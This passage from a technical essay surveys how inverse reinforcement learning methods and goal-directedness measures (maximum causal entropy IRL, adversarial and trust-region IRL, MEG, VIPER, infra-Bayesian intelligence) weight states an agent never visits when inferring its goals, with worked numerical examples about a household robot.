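The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Twenty choices between two actions produce more than a million trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using dynamic programming, which works through the states in two passes.

The backward pass starts from the end of the trajectories. For each state, it adds up exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. An action's probability is its share of this sum. If B is worth 2 and A is worth 0, B contributes e² = 7.39 and A contributes 1, so the agent chooses B with probability 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. The forward pass starts in the hallway and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the agent reaches each state. Over ten runs, it reaches B 8.8 times on average.

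The backward pass also produces a number for C, and the logarithm of that number is a version of C's value. The forward pass then multiplies by the chance of arriving at C, which is zero. The algorithm computes both value and visits, two of the possible meanings of "prefer", but only visits enter the gradient. An investigator could use the backward pass to give the locked room some weight, but couldn't check that weight against the recordings.

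Dynamic programming requires a complete list of states and the result of every action in each. A road map provides both. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states and collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. To save time, they compared each recorded route only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. A road that appears in none of those routes has no expected visits, so the method treats it like the locked room, even though any driver could have turned into it.

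They trained the model on 20% of the usable trips and tested it on the rest. The route it rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned rewards predict ordinary trips, but weaker evidence about roads that taxi drivers avoid, because the test trips came from the same drivers in the same city.

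Approximating this calculation can affect the learned rewards. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced an exact algorithm for the original model and found that it learned rewards better than approximate algorithms did.

### Correcting for luck

When actions have random results, the 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of the chance events in it. This can greatly exaggerate how often an agent would reach a desirable but unlikely state.

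Suppose a robot can go to room A, which is worth 1, or take a lift that goes to a room worth 5 one time in twenty and otherwise to a basement worth 0. The trajectory to A has a weight of e¹ = 2.72. The lift ride to the better room has a weight of 0.05 × e⁵ = 7.42, and the ride to the basement has a weight of 0.95 × e⁰ = 0.95. The model therefore predicts that 67% of runs end in the better room, but a robot that always took the lift would get there in only 5% of runs. If all ten recorded runs end in A, the gradient on the better room is −6.7, even though no policy would average more than half a visit to that room over ten runs.

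Ziebart corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the revised method counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes each one. It averages over chance events before it compares actions:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over all actions a.

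The agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Ignoring discounting, the lift is now worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The agent takes it in 32% of runs and reaches the better room an average of 0.16 times in ten runs. The gradient there is therefore −0.16 instead of −6.7. In environments without random transitions, the two methods give the same answer.

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the correction as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's randomness. Without the correction, the learned policy may head for the most unpredictable parts of the state space.

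The mistake can also distort the rewards of states the agent did visit. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the 2008 model predicts that a third of runs will take the shortcut and reach the goal. If all ten recorded runs take the safe route, the gradient for the reward of its middle section is +3.3. The algorithm would start to infer that the agent values that section for its own sake, even though the danger of the shortcut already explains the choice.

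### Estimating visits from samples

Dynamic programming is impractical for a robot arm, which has a continuous range of positions and touches objects whose weight and friction nobody has measured. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the expected visits by running the robot instead. They collect sample trajectories from some other policy, whose probability of producing τ is q(τ), and give each sample the importance weight

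w(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).

Dividing by q corrects for sampling from the wrong policy. If the sampling policy chooses between the rooms at random, then under the candidate where B is worth 2 and A is worth 0, each run to B has a weight of 7.39/0.5 = 14.8 and each run to A has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. With equal numbers of runs to each room, B gets 88% of the total weight, the same as in the exact calculation.

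The estimate's accuracy depends on the samples. If the sampling policy goes to B once in a hundred runs, twenty runs will all miss B about 82% of the time. B's estimated weight is then zero, the same as if B were unreachable. Earlier methods sampled uniformly or stayed close to the demonstrations. Staying close makes it particularly easy to miss distant states that the candidate's agent would seek out.

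Guided cost learning addresses this by using reinforcement learning to improve the sampling policy under the current reward estimate. If the estimate gives B a high reward, later samples should include more runs to B, and the algorithm can then lower that reward because the recordings contain no such runs. Finn and colleagues report that this adaptation was crucial for good results on complex robots. Their method doesn't need a model of the dynamics in advance, but it requires running the real system. A state that the sampling policy never reaches still gets no penalty.

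Leaving the states the demonstrator visited out of the samples causes a different problem. If every sample ends in B, the estimate of Z contains only B, and the gradient stays at +10 on A and −10 on B however far apart the rewards become. Finn and colleagues report that their objective often became unbounded in this way when they used small batches, so they added the demonstrations to the samples.

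### Using a classifier

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents adversarial IRL, which does not use importance weights. A learner acts in the environment while a classifier tries to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's recorded ones. The classifier's output determines the learner's reward, so the learner gets more reward when it behaves like the demonstrator.

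An ideal classifier compares how often each state appears in the recordings and in the learner's runs. If ten recorded runs end in A, and the learner ends five of its ten runs in A and five in B, the classifier's probability that a visit came from the recordings is 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds, in A and zero in B. No training example comes from C, so the same calculation would divide zero by zero, and the score for C depends on how the neural network generalises from the other rooms.

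B's ideal score is minus infinity if the learner ever goes there. In practice, each training step lowers the score by a limited amount, which grows with the share of the learner's visits that go to B. Gleave and Toyer prove that this update matches the maximum entropy gradient, up to a constant factor, in deterministic environments without discounting. Their proof requires the learner to be optimal for the current reward, but training doesn't guarantee that it ever is. The weights therefore depend on the learner's actual behavior. If it hasn't yet found the way to B, B gets no penalty, even if B is the best room under the current reward.

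Like guided cost learning, adversarial IRL needs to interact with the environment but does not need a description of it. Fu and colleagues separate the learned score into a reward for the present state and a term that captures how promising the next state is. They prove that the reward term can recover the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition called decomposability, and if the true reward depends only on the state.

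Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. The decomposability condition holds if chains of these links connect all the states. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a chequerboard on which the agent must move to an adjacent square at every step. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no chain connects the black squares to the white ones. Allowing the agent to stay where it is links the two colours. A locked room also violates the condition, because there is no state from which the agent could reach both a state inside the room and a state outside it in one step. We therefore can't use the theorem to compare rewards inside the room with rewards elsewhere.

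Even in an ordinary experiment, the state after an episode ends can be important yet have no data. Gleave and Toyer warn that implementations often implicitly give this state a reward of exactly zero. If the reward network can produce only positive rewards, the learner will always try to prolong the episode, regardless of what the demonstrator did. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes, which avoid the problem.

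### Trust Region IRL

Several recent methods avoid adversarial training, which can be unstable. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) shows that the standard non-adversarial methods explicitly or implicitly maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour. These methods probably also penalise states that the expert passed up, because maximising the likelihood produces that penalty.

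Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change both the size of the penalty and the way the algorithm obtains the policy behind it. At each iteration, their algorithm moves the reward part of the way towards a logarithm:

R_new = (1 − ε) R + ε β log(ρ_E / ρ_π).

Here ρ_E and ρ_π are the visitation distributions of the demonstrator and the current policy over state-action pairs, ε is the step size, and β sets the weight on matching the demonstrator relative to keeping choices random. For a state missing from the recordings, the exact logarithm would be minus infinity, but the algorithm estimates the ratio with a classifier, which in practice gives a finite number.

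Suppose β is 1 and the classifier's estimate implies that 1% of the demonstrator's visits are to B. The logarithm is −2.5 if the current policy goes to B 12% of the time, and −4.5 if it goes there 88% of the time. The maximum entropy gradient is more than seven times as large in the second case as in the first, but the penalty here less than doubles. Compared with that gradient, the penalty depends less on how strongly the candidate prefers B and more on the estimate of how rare B is in the recordings. If that estimate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the penalty would grow by 2.3 in both cases. This difference concerns the path the algorithm takes, since its target solution approaches that of maximum causal entropy IRL as β grows.

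Classical IRL also has to find a new near-optimal policy each time the reward changes, which takes a lot of computation for a complex robot. Diwan and colleagues let the policy change only slightly, within a "trust region" around the previous one. They then shrink the reward update to match, from ε to ε/(1 + η), where η measures how much the limit restrained the policy. With ε = 0.2 and η = 3, for example, the update is 0.05. They prove that the new policy is exactly optimal, in the maximum causal entropy sense, for this corrected reward. The expected visits therefore again come from an agent that is optimal for the candidate reward, rather than from a learner that is not yet optimal for it. The guarantee is only approximate when neural networks estimate the ratio.

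The method had an aggregate score of 0.79 on eight simulated locomotion tasks, including walking and running with a humanoid robot, while GAIL scored 0.33 and adversarial IRL scored 0.17. The expert's score is 1 on this scale.

A more relevant test for unvisited states is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy starts out behaving differently, so it may enter states that the original learner had stopped visiting, and a misleading reward there could trap it. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, the new policy scored 0.63 with the trust region reward and 0.10 with the reward from adversarial IRL. When the researchers shortened and disabled Ant's front legs, the scores were 0.89 and 0.42. The half-cheetah task with Mars's gravity was harder, and the new policy scored only 0.30 with the trust region reward. Some of the advantage may come from the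 features that Diwan and colleagues built into their reward for these tests. They acknowledge that rewards are still ambiguous when the dynamics change.

### Distributional IRL

The methods described so far compare average returns, where a return is the total reward from one run. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the whole distribution of returns and treat the reward in each state as random. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator is no more likely than the learner to get a return below any given threshold.

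Distributional methods allow another explanation for why an agent avoids a state. Suppose state A always gives a reward of 1, while state B gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. A robot that dislikes risk will go to A every time, although the average rewards are the same. Maximum entropy IRL would assign B a lower reward, but a distributional method can infer that B has the same average reward as A and is only less reliable.

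Wu and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with two rewarding goals, one of which gave a variable reward. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. Their method inferred that both goals had high rewards and that the reward at the variable goal varied. A Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the variability and wrongly assigned high rewards to the lower left corner of the grid. The agent visited the variable goal in one run, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could learn the same about a goal the agent never visited. The inference also depends on the attitude to risk that the investigator assumes in advance. Wu and colleagues report that this assumption matters little unless it is far from the agent's real attitude.

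The method works offline, meaning that it learns from fixed recordings without running anything in the environment. Wu and colleagues take states only from the demonstrations and sample the current policy's actions in them, so only states in the demonstrations can receive weight. In the building with three rooms, the hallway is in the recordings, so the algorithm can sample the policy's choice of the door to B and lower the reward for that choice. But it doesn't simulate what the policy would do inside B, so the states there get no weight of their own, like those inside the locked room. Their rewards depend on the prior and on how the neural network generalises.

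A policy that stays close to the recorded states can still do well. On a half-cheetah task with occasional penalties for running too fast, the method scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for behavioural cloning. That result doesn't test the rewards in states far from the recordings, which is why conservative offline methods such as BiCQL-ML lower their estimates for actions missing from the data.

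## How can an explanation be scored on states outside the dataset?

IRL algorithms weight unvisited states as a side effect of fitting a reward. An investigator who has a few candidate goals can instead choose the weights directly and assess how well each candidate explains the agent's behaviour. Morgan Rogers, who has written several essays on goal-directed behaviour, judges explanations by three criteria. An accurate explanation predicts what the agent does, a powerful one makes definite predictions about many aspects of the behaviour under many conditions, and a simple one is short when written out in full.

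Scoring an explanation only on recorded behaviour can favour the wrong goal. In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers discusses a wasp that flies into a syrup trap. "The wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts this better than "the wasp wants sugar", since a trapped wasp soon dies and collects no more syrup. Rogers's remedy is to include the limits of the wasp's abilities in the explanation. Another is to consider more conditions, such as an empty trap next to an open dish of syrup, where the two goals would predict different flights.

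Rogers penalises narrow scope by listing the parameters that affect the behaviour, putting a probability distribution over their values, and averaging the explanation's accuracy over that distribution. The distribution can reflect how often the investigator expects each condition to occur or how often it occurred in the observations. For the household robot, the second option gives the eleventh room no weight, so "seeks the dock" and "seeks bright light" still tie. If half the weight goes to rooms where the dock and the window are apart, one of the two explanations will score much lower. A plain average also assumes a distribution, since it weights all conditions equally.

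Simplicity matters because accuracy and breadth alone would give a perfect score to a table of the robot's action in every possible state. But simplicity also depends on the choice of programming language. "Multiply by 8" is a single operation in one language and three operations in a language that can only double. When two explanations are about equally long in any reasonable language, the comparison depends on accuracy and the weights used in the average.

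### A formula for preference weights

The formula below is an illustration, not an established method. It combines agreement on the trajectory dataset D with agreement on unvisited states:

Score(g) = (1 − λ) A_D(g) + λ Σ w(s) A(g, s), summing over all unvisited states s

w(s) = μ(s) exp(β V(s)) / Z.

A_D(g) is the share of recorded actions that candidate goal g predicts correctly. A(g, s) is 1 if g predicts the policy's action in state s and 0 otherwise. V(s) is the estimated value of s to the policy, and Z makes the weights add up to 1.

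The second term requires the policy's actual action in each unvisited state, so only someone who can query the policy can calculate it. With recordings alone, an investigator can still use the weights to see how much a disagreement between two candidate explanations would matter, but can't tell which one is right.

In a small example, the robot has four unvisited states with values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Explanation A predicts its action correctly in the states worth 0, 1 and 2. Explanation B is correct only in the state worth 3. With equal base weights, the results are:

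| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the state worth 0 | 25% | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Weight of the state worth 1 | 25% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| Weight of the state worth 2 | 25% | 28% | 24% | 12% |
| Weight of the state worth 3 | 25% | 46% | 64% | 86% |
| Score of explanation A | 75% | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Score of explanation B | 25% | 46% | 64% | 86% |

Uniform weights favour A by 75 to 25, but β = 1 favours B by about 64 to 36. The lead changes at a β of about 0.61. Both results are valid, because A is more useful for predicting how the robot crosses the room, and B for predicting what it does once it reaches the place it likes best.

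The exponential form makes w(s) the probability that a Boltzmann-rational robot would pick s if it could choose directly among the four states. The β here could then be the same as the β in the Boltzmann model, but an investigator may also set it separately to control how much preferences influence the test.

The effect of β depends on the scale of V. Doubling every reward doubles every value, which changes the weights as much as doubling β would. In the example, that would cut A's score from 36% to 14%, although an optimal robot would behave as before. Rescaling V to run from 0 to 1 solves this, but then one extreme state can change the weights of all the others. Adding a constant to every value has no effect on the weights, because it cancels out in Z.

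The base measure μ sets how much each state counts before preferences are applied. If μ is equal for all states, the result depends on how finely the investigator divides the world. Suppose a more detailed map splits the state worth 0 into ten states, each also worth 0, and A is correct in all of them. With β = 1, the scores become almost exactly 50 to 50, with A very slightly ahead, even though the robot has not changed. Giving the ten small states the same total weight as the original one would avoid this, so μ should reflect something real, such as floor area or how often a situation is likely to come up.

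The mixing share λ sets how much the unvisited states count compared with the recordings. If A predicts 95% of the recorded actions and B predicts 80%, B scores higher overall (with β = 1) only if λ is above about 0.34. An investigator who trusts the recordings much more than the estimate of V will want a small λ, and then the preference weights have little effect.

### Each candidate can set its own test

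V(s) is the value of a state to the policy, which depends on the goal the investigator is trying to infer. The investigator could calculate V under the candidate goal being scored, but then the weights used to test each candidate would depend on that candidate.

Suppose explanation B values the four states at 0, 1, 2 and 3, as before, and candidate goal A values them in reverse, at 3, 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, if we weight the states by A's values, A scores 97% and B scores 3%. If we weight them by B's values, A scores 36% and B scores 64%. If we score each explanation using its own values, A gets 97% and B gets 64%, but we can't compare these scores because they come from two different tests.

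A poor explanation can score even higher. Suppose one of the four states is a gap behind a cupboard where the robot gets stuck. The candidate "the robot wants to be behind the cupboard" is the same kind of explanation as "the wasp wants to be in the trap". It correctly predicts that the robot will stay in the gap, but mispredicts its actions in the other three states. If it assigns a value of 10 to the gap and 0 to the other states, the gap gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the candidate's score is nearly perfect.

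Maximum entropy IRL also uses the candidate's own preferences, but a heavy weight on an unvisited state always lowers the candidate's score. In the formula above, a heavy weight raises the score whenever the candidate's prediction in that state is correct.

### Three replies to the circularity

One reply is to average the weights over all the candidates. The investigator starts with some degree of belief in each candidate, averages their weights in proportion to those beliefs, and scores every candidate with the averaged weights. The investigator then uses the scores to update the beliefs, recomputes the average, and repeats.

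The result depends on how the investigator updates the beliefs. If the new belief in A is A's share of the total score, it rises from 50% to 66%, 76% and 82%, and eventually settles at 92%, as it does from any other starting point. If the investigator instead multiplies each belief by the candidate's score, as in Bayesian updating, any starting belief in A above about 24% leads to 100%, and any below it leads to 0%. But the robot does nothing new between rounds, so the growing confidence comes from reusing the same four observations. Averaging once is easier to defend, but it still gives little weight to states that aren't valuable under any candidate, which is a problem if the true goal isn't on the list.

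The second reply is to measure the policy's preferences separately, for example by offering it choices between states. The candidates then don't influence V, and all of them are scored with the same weights. This seems to be the best option when the policy can be queried, provided that the measurement doesn't assume one of the candidates. Any error in V will still affect every score. The choices are also evidence about the goal, so mispredicting them counts against a candidate whatever the weights are.

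*Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) gives an example of how to check weights independently. Zhang and Kashima's system uses people's comparisons of recorded trajectories to learn both a reward function and how much each state matters to those comparisons. They assumed that only a few states matter, so they penalised large weights. In early trials, almost all the weights fell to nearly zero, probably because they started small and the penalty kept them there. They fixed this by introducing the penalty gradually.

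They then tested the weights without using the learned reward. They deleted the highest-weighted state-action pairs from expert recordings, 10% at a time and up to 40%, trained a behavioural clone on the rest, and measured how much worse it performed. Deleting more important states should hurt the clone more. On 17 datasets, the learned weights identified critical states better than the size of the learned rewards did. Zhang and Kashima also considered treating the most frequent states as the most important, but rejected this because an agent often spends most of its time in states that hardly matter, such as open space in BeamRider, a video game where the aim is to destroy enemy spacecraft. Their test works only on expert recordings, since deleting a bad decision might improve the clone. It also cannot check the weight of a state that isn't in the recordings.

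The third reply is to set β to 0 and use one fixed μ for every candidate. This removes the circularity completely and requires no estimate of V. But it also loses the benefit of weighting by preferences, and in the four-state example A wins again.

A fixed μ can be fair and still do little to distinguish between candidates. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an environment as a collection of levels and calls a level distinguishing if a true goal and a proxy for it lead to different behavior there. If only 1% of μ falls on distinguishing states, the agreement scores of two candidates can differ by at most one percentage point. For the household robot, this would happen if μ covered a thousand rooms and the dock was under the window in 990 of them. The paper mainly studies policies that meet almost no distinguishing levels in training and almost only distinguishing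 levels afterwards. For such a policy, a μ based on the training environment would hide the difference between the two goals, which matters in almost every level the policy meets after training.

When none of the three replies is clearly right, the investigator can score every candidate goal under every candidate's weights, as well as under a fixed μ. If one goal scores best even under its rivals' weights, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of weights. In the four-state example, neither A nor B does this, so the data don't settle which goal is right.

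*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind behavioural and mechanistic approaches and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Choosing the weights is one step that depends on the observer's judgement. However, once the weights are public, anyone can reproduce the score, and people who disagree can point to the states they would weight differently.

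### Weighting by the policy's own visits

Another way to keep candidates from choosing the weights is to count each state by how often the policy visits it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this in a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It expresses how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. In an ordinary environment with states and actions, the score of policy π for a utility function U (the total reward of a run) is

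MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for U with rationality β, n is the number of available actions, and the sum is over every decision in a run. E_π is the average over runs of π itself.

In the simplest example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β gives a model that also predicts 80%, with an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG allows β to be negative.

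Choosing the best β for each goal also solves the scale problem. Doubling the utility function halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues prove both this and that a system always scores zero for anything it can't influence.

The average is over the policy's own runs, so unvisited states have no weight. For example, MacDermott and colleagues trained optimal policies in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one side, using goal regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the policy's score for its true reward fell, because more policies would do well and success became weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when the researchers instead let an algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function. An optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts it very well. The narrower goal loses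 no score for ignoring the farther squares, because the policy doesn't need to go there.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if their first actions lead them to different regions. Suppose two robots have the same policy except in the hallway, where one turns right and the other turns left. On the right, the policy takes ten perfect steps to the dock, and on the left it chooses at random between two actions ten times. For the goal of reaching the dock, the robot that turns right can score up to 7.6, while the one that turns left scores at most 0.69. This difference is sensible if we want to measure what the robots do in practice, but misleading if we want to know what either would do on the other side of the hallway.

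Recorded data aren't enough to calculate MEG. An average over trajectories can replace E_π, but finding π_β requires running other policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and observing how behaviour changes might distinguish true goals from goals that fit only one distribution of states, but they leave this to future work.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer saw everything, designed the environments and tested the agent in them, and if the agent were optimal and generalised perfectly. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

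### Weighting by the cost of a mistake

Preferring a state and needing to act correctly in it are different things. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, weight states by how much the choice of action matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, approximates a neural network's policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The weight of a state is

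l(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a.

A state's weight is the difference in value between following the original policy and taking the worst available action first. A state where every action is equally good therefore has a weight of zero, even if its value is very high.

VIPER's weights can differ greatly from preference weights. With γ = 0.9, the robot's dock is worth 10. If the robot rolls off the dock by mistake, it can roll straight back, so the worst action loses only 0.9. Suppose another tile, five steps from the dock, is at the top of a staircase, and a robot that falls down the stairs never gets any more reward. That tile is worth 5.9, and the worst action there loses all of it. With β = 1 and equal base weights, preference weighting counts the dock about 60 times as much as the tile by the stairs, while VIPER's formula counts the tile more than six times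 as much as the dock.

Bastani and colleagues prove that counting how often each policy agrees with the original can rank two policies in the wrong order. In their example, one policy rarely disagrees with the original but earns nothing because its few mistakes are fatal, while another disagrees much more often but earns almost the maximum. With 30 steps, the first could earn 0 and the second 29.5, out of a possible 30. The weighted loss ranks them correctly.

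VIPER also chooses which states to include by running the current decision tree, recording the states it visits, and querying the original policy for its action in each one. It adds these state-action pairs to the data, resamples the data according to l(s), and trains a new tree. If the tree makes a mistake that leads somewhere the original policy never goes, the next round includes states from there. An investigator could test a candidate goal in the same way, by running π_g and querying the observed policy in the states that π_g reaches. If a candidate sends the robot to the window, it would then be scored on whether it predicts what the real robot does there. The candidate determines which states are tested, but it can't raise its score by leading to states where the real robot acts differently from its prediction.

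With VIPER, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played perfectly on a symbolic version of the video game Pong. The trees were about a tenth of the size of those from DAgger, an earlier imitation algorithm that ignores how serious each mistake is. By Rogers's criteria, VIPER's trees are accurate but not very simple. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such trees are too deep for people to work through themselves, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action.

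VIPER normally takes V and Q from the training of the original policy, where the reward is known. When the goal is unknown, that would bring back the circularity. For policies without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each action. If the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 98% and 2%, the state's weight is the difference between their logarithms, 3.9. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, it is only 0.2. These weights require no candidate goal, but they measure how strongly the policy favors one action, which it may do even when little depends on the choice.

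### Choosing states that help an observer

An explanation can also consist of examples. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) look for a small set of states and actions from which an observer can work out the rest of the policy, and they test the result on states outside the set. A state is therefore important if seeing the agent's action there improves the observer's predictions elsewhere, whether or not the agent prefers that state.

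Which states help depends on how the observer generalises. Lage and colleagues compared two models: an observer who uses IRL, and one who uses imitation and expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. The researchers used a different selection algorithm for each kind of observer, and tried them on a 9 × 9 grid with coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment. For the examples they later showed to people, the two models predicted this share of actions correctly in the remaining states:

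| Examples chosen for | Imitation observer, HIV | IRL observer, HIV | Imitation observer, grid | IRL observer, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 89% | 44% | 63% | 20% |
| IRL | 76% | 91% | 24% | 91% |

In the grid, an IRL observer got 91% right with examples chosen for IRL and only 20% with examples chosen for imitation, which is no better than guessing among five actions. Lage and colleagues picked these examples because they showed the pattern clearly. The averages over 75 repetitions were similar, with some exceptions such as Pac-Man, where the IRL observer did about equally well with either kind of example.

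They then asked 147 people to study a set of examples and predict the agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, 78% of the participants described something like imitation, and only one described IRL. Those who saw the examples chosen for imitation got 45% right, compared with 33% for those who saw the examples chosen for IRL. Guessing would give 25%. In the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference (38% and 37%). Participants there who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Nobody was assigned a method, so the participants who inferred a goal may have just understood the task better.

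Even with carefully chosen examples, Lage and colleagues needed a distribution over states for their test. In the grid and in Pac-Man they counted every unseen state once, and in the HIV simulator they used states from five runs of 200 steps. They also measured how much reward the reconstructed policy would lose, which didn't always agree with how accurately it predicted actions. In the HIV simulator, one combination of examples and observer predicted few actions correctly but lost little reward. Its mistakes were apparently in states where the choice of action hardly mattered, and VIPER's weights are meant to handle such states.

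For inferring goals, the most useful idea here is probably to separate the choice of where to test the robot from the choice of how much each state counts in the score. The eleventh room is an excellent place to query the robot because the dock goal and the light goal imply different actions there. But the room's weight in the final score should depend on what the investigator wants to predict, so it may not need to be large.

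### Weighting whole environments

Instead of weighting the states in one building, an investigator can weight possible buildings and ask how well the policy does across all of them. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define the intelligence of an agent with respect to a goal in roughly this way. They compare the agent's policy with policies drawn at random and calculate

g = −log Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the agent).

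An agent that only one in 1,024 random policies can match has an intelligence of 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. Each policy's performance is its average over the hypotheses about the world, weighted by their probability.

*PreDCA*, an overview of an alignment proposal by Kosoy, explains how to turn this measure into an inference about goals. The probability of a utility function U is proportional to

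2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well under U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. Suppose that a program for the dock goal takes 10 bits, and that one in 2²⁰ random policies does as well as the robot. A more elaborate goal takes 25 bits, but only one policy in 2³⁰ does as well. The dock goal comes out 32 times as likely, since 20 − 10 exceeds 30 − 25 by 5 bits. The robot doesn't have to be optimal for either goal.

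The result also depends on how the investigator draws random policies. If all sequences of actions are equally likely, the method can overfit. For example, a robot might have a program a million bits long and make ten million choices between two actions, 10% of them mistakes. The useless goal "do exactly what this program does" takes a million bits to describe, but only one random policy in 2 to the power of ten million satisfies it. The dock goal takes very few bits to describe, but about one policy in 2 to the power of 5.3 million makes no more mistakes than the robot. The useless goal therefore scores much better. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing simple policies more often. The robot's own program then has a probability of at least about one in 2 to the power of a million, so the useless goal gains at most about a million bits for being hard to satisfy, and the length of its description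 cancels that gain.

Gillen and colleagues, in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, adapt this approach to a future AI system that would learn a model of the world and use it to infer what its human operator values. They evaluate the operator's policy over a distribution of possible worlds, but say they don't know which distribution to use.

One option is to use the AI system's current beliefs about the world. But the test then begins from the present situation, in which the operator may be about to die. For the household robot, this would be like starting the test as the robot tips over the edge of the stairs. Every policy does equally badly from there, so the robot's intelligence is zero for any goal. Gillen and colleagues consider starting the simulation at the beginning of the agent's life instead, but they find this odd and hard to define.

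The other option is a prior that favours simple worlds. Kosoy and Appel suggest one, and the older Legg–Hutter measure uses one too. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes that measure as an agent's expected utility over a Solomonoff distribution of environments. In such a distribution, each extra bit in a world's description roughly halves its weight. If an empty corridor takes 20 bits to describe and a furnished building 1,020, the corridor gets 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight, so the robot's behaviour around docks, windows and stairs would hardly count. Gillen and colleagues object that agents that do well in extremely simple, unrealistic worlds would dominate the results.

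Weighting environments lets the locked room affect the score without an estimate of V, because its door is open in some of the possible buildings. Within each building, though, the measure counts only what happens when the policy runs, so a room that the robot could enter but never does has no influence. If many of the simulated buildings have layouts that no customer has, the score will also depend on behaviour that nobody will ever see. A manufacturer could avoid that by sampling the buildings from its customers' floor plans, but it would need to know in advance where people will use the robot.

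## How can one find out which states a policy prefers?

Measuring a policy's preferences directly avoids using the candidate goals to decide how those same goals are tested. Depending on the policy, one can read a value estimate inside it, start it in new places, make it choose between two states, or ask it about its preferences. These methods need different kinds of access to the policy, and none measures the goal itself.

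### Reading the policy's own value estimate

Some policies calculate values to act. A deep Q-network estimates Q(s, a) for each action from an image of the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Anyone with access to the network can feed it an image of an unvisited state and read the estimates without running the agent. If the household robot worked this way, its engineers could show it a photograph of the eleventh room and read its estimates for the actions available there.

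Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated the images automatically in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a second network, the generator, on 10,000 frames of an agent playing a video game, until it could turn any list of 100 numbers into a plausible frame. A search can then adjust the numbers to find frames where the agent gives even the worst action a high Q-value, frames where it gives even the best action a low one, or frames where the best and worst actions' Q-values are furthest apart. This last group is close to the states VIPER weights most heavily.

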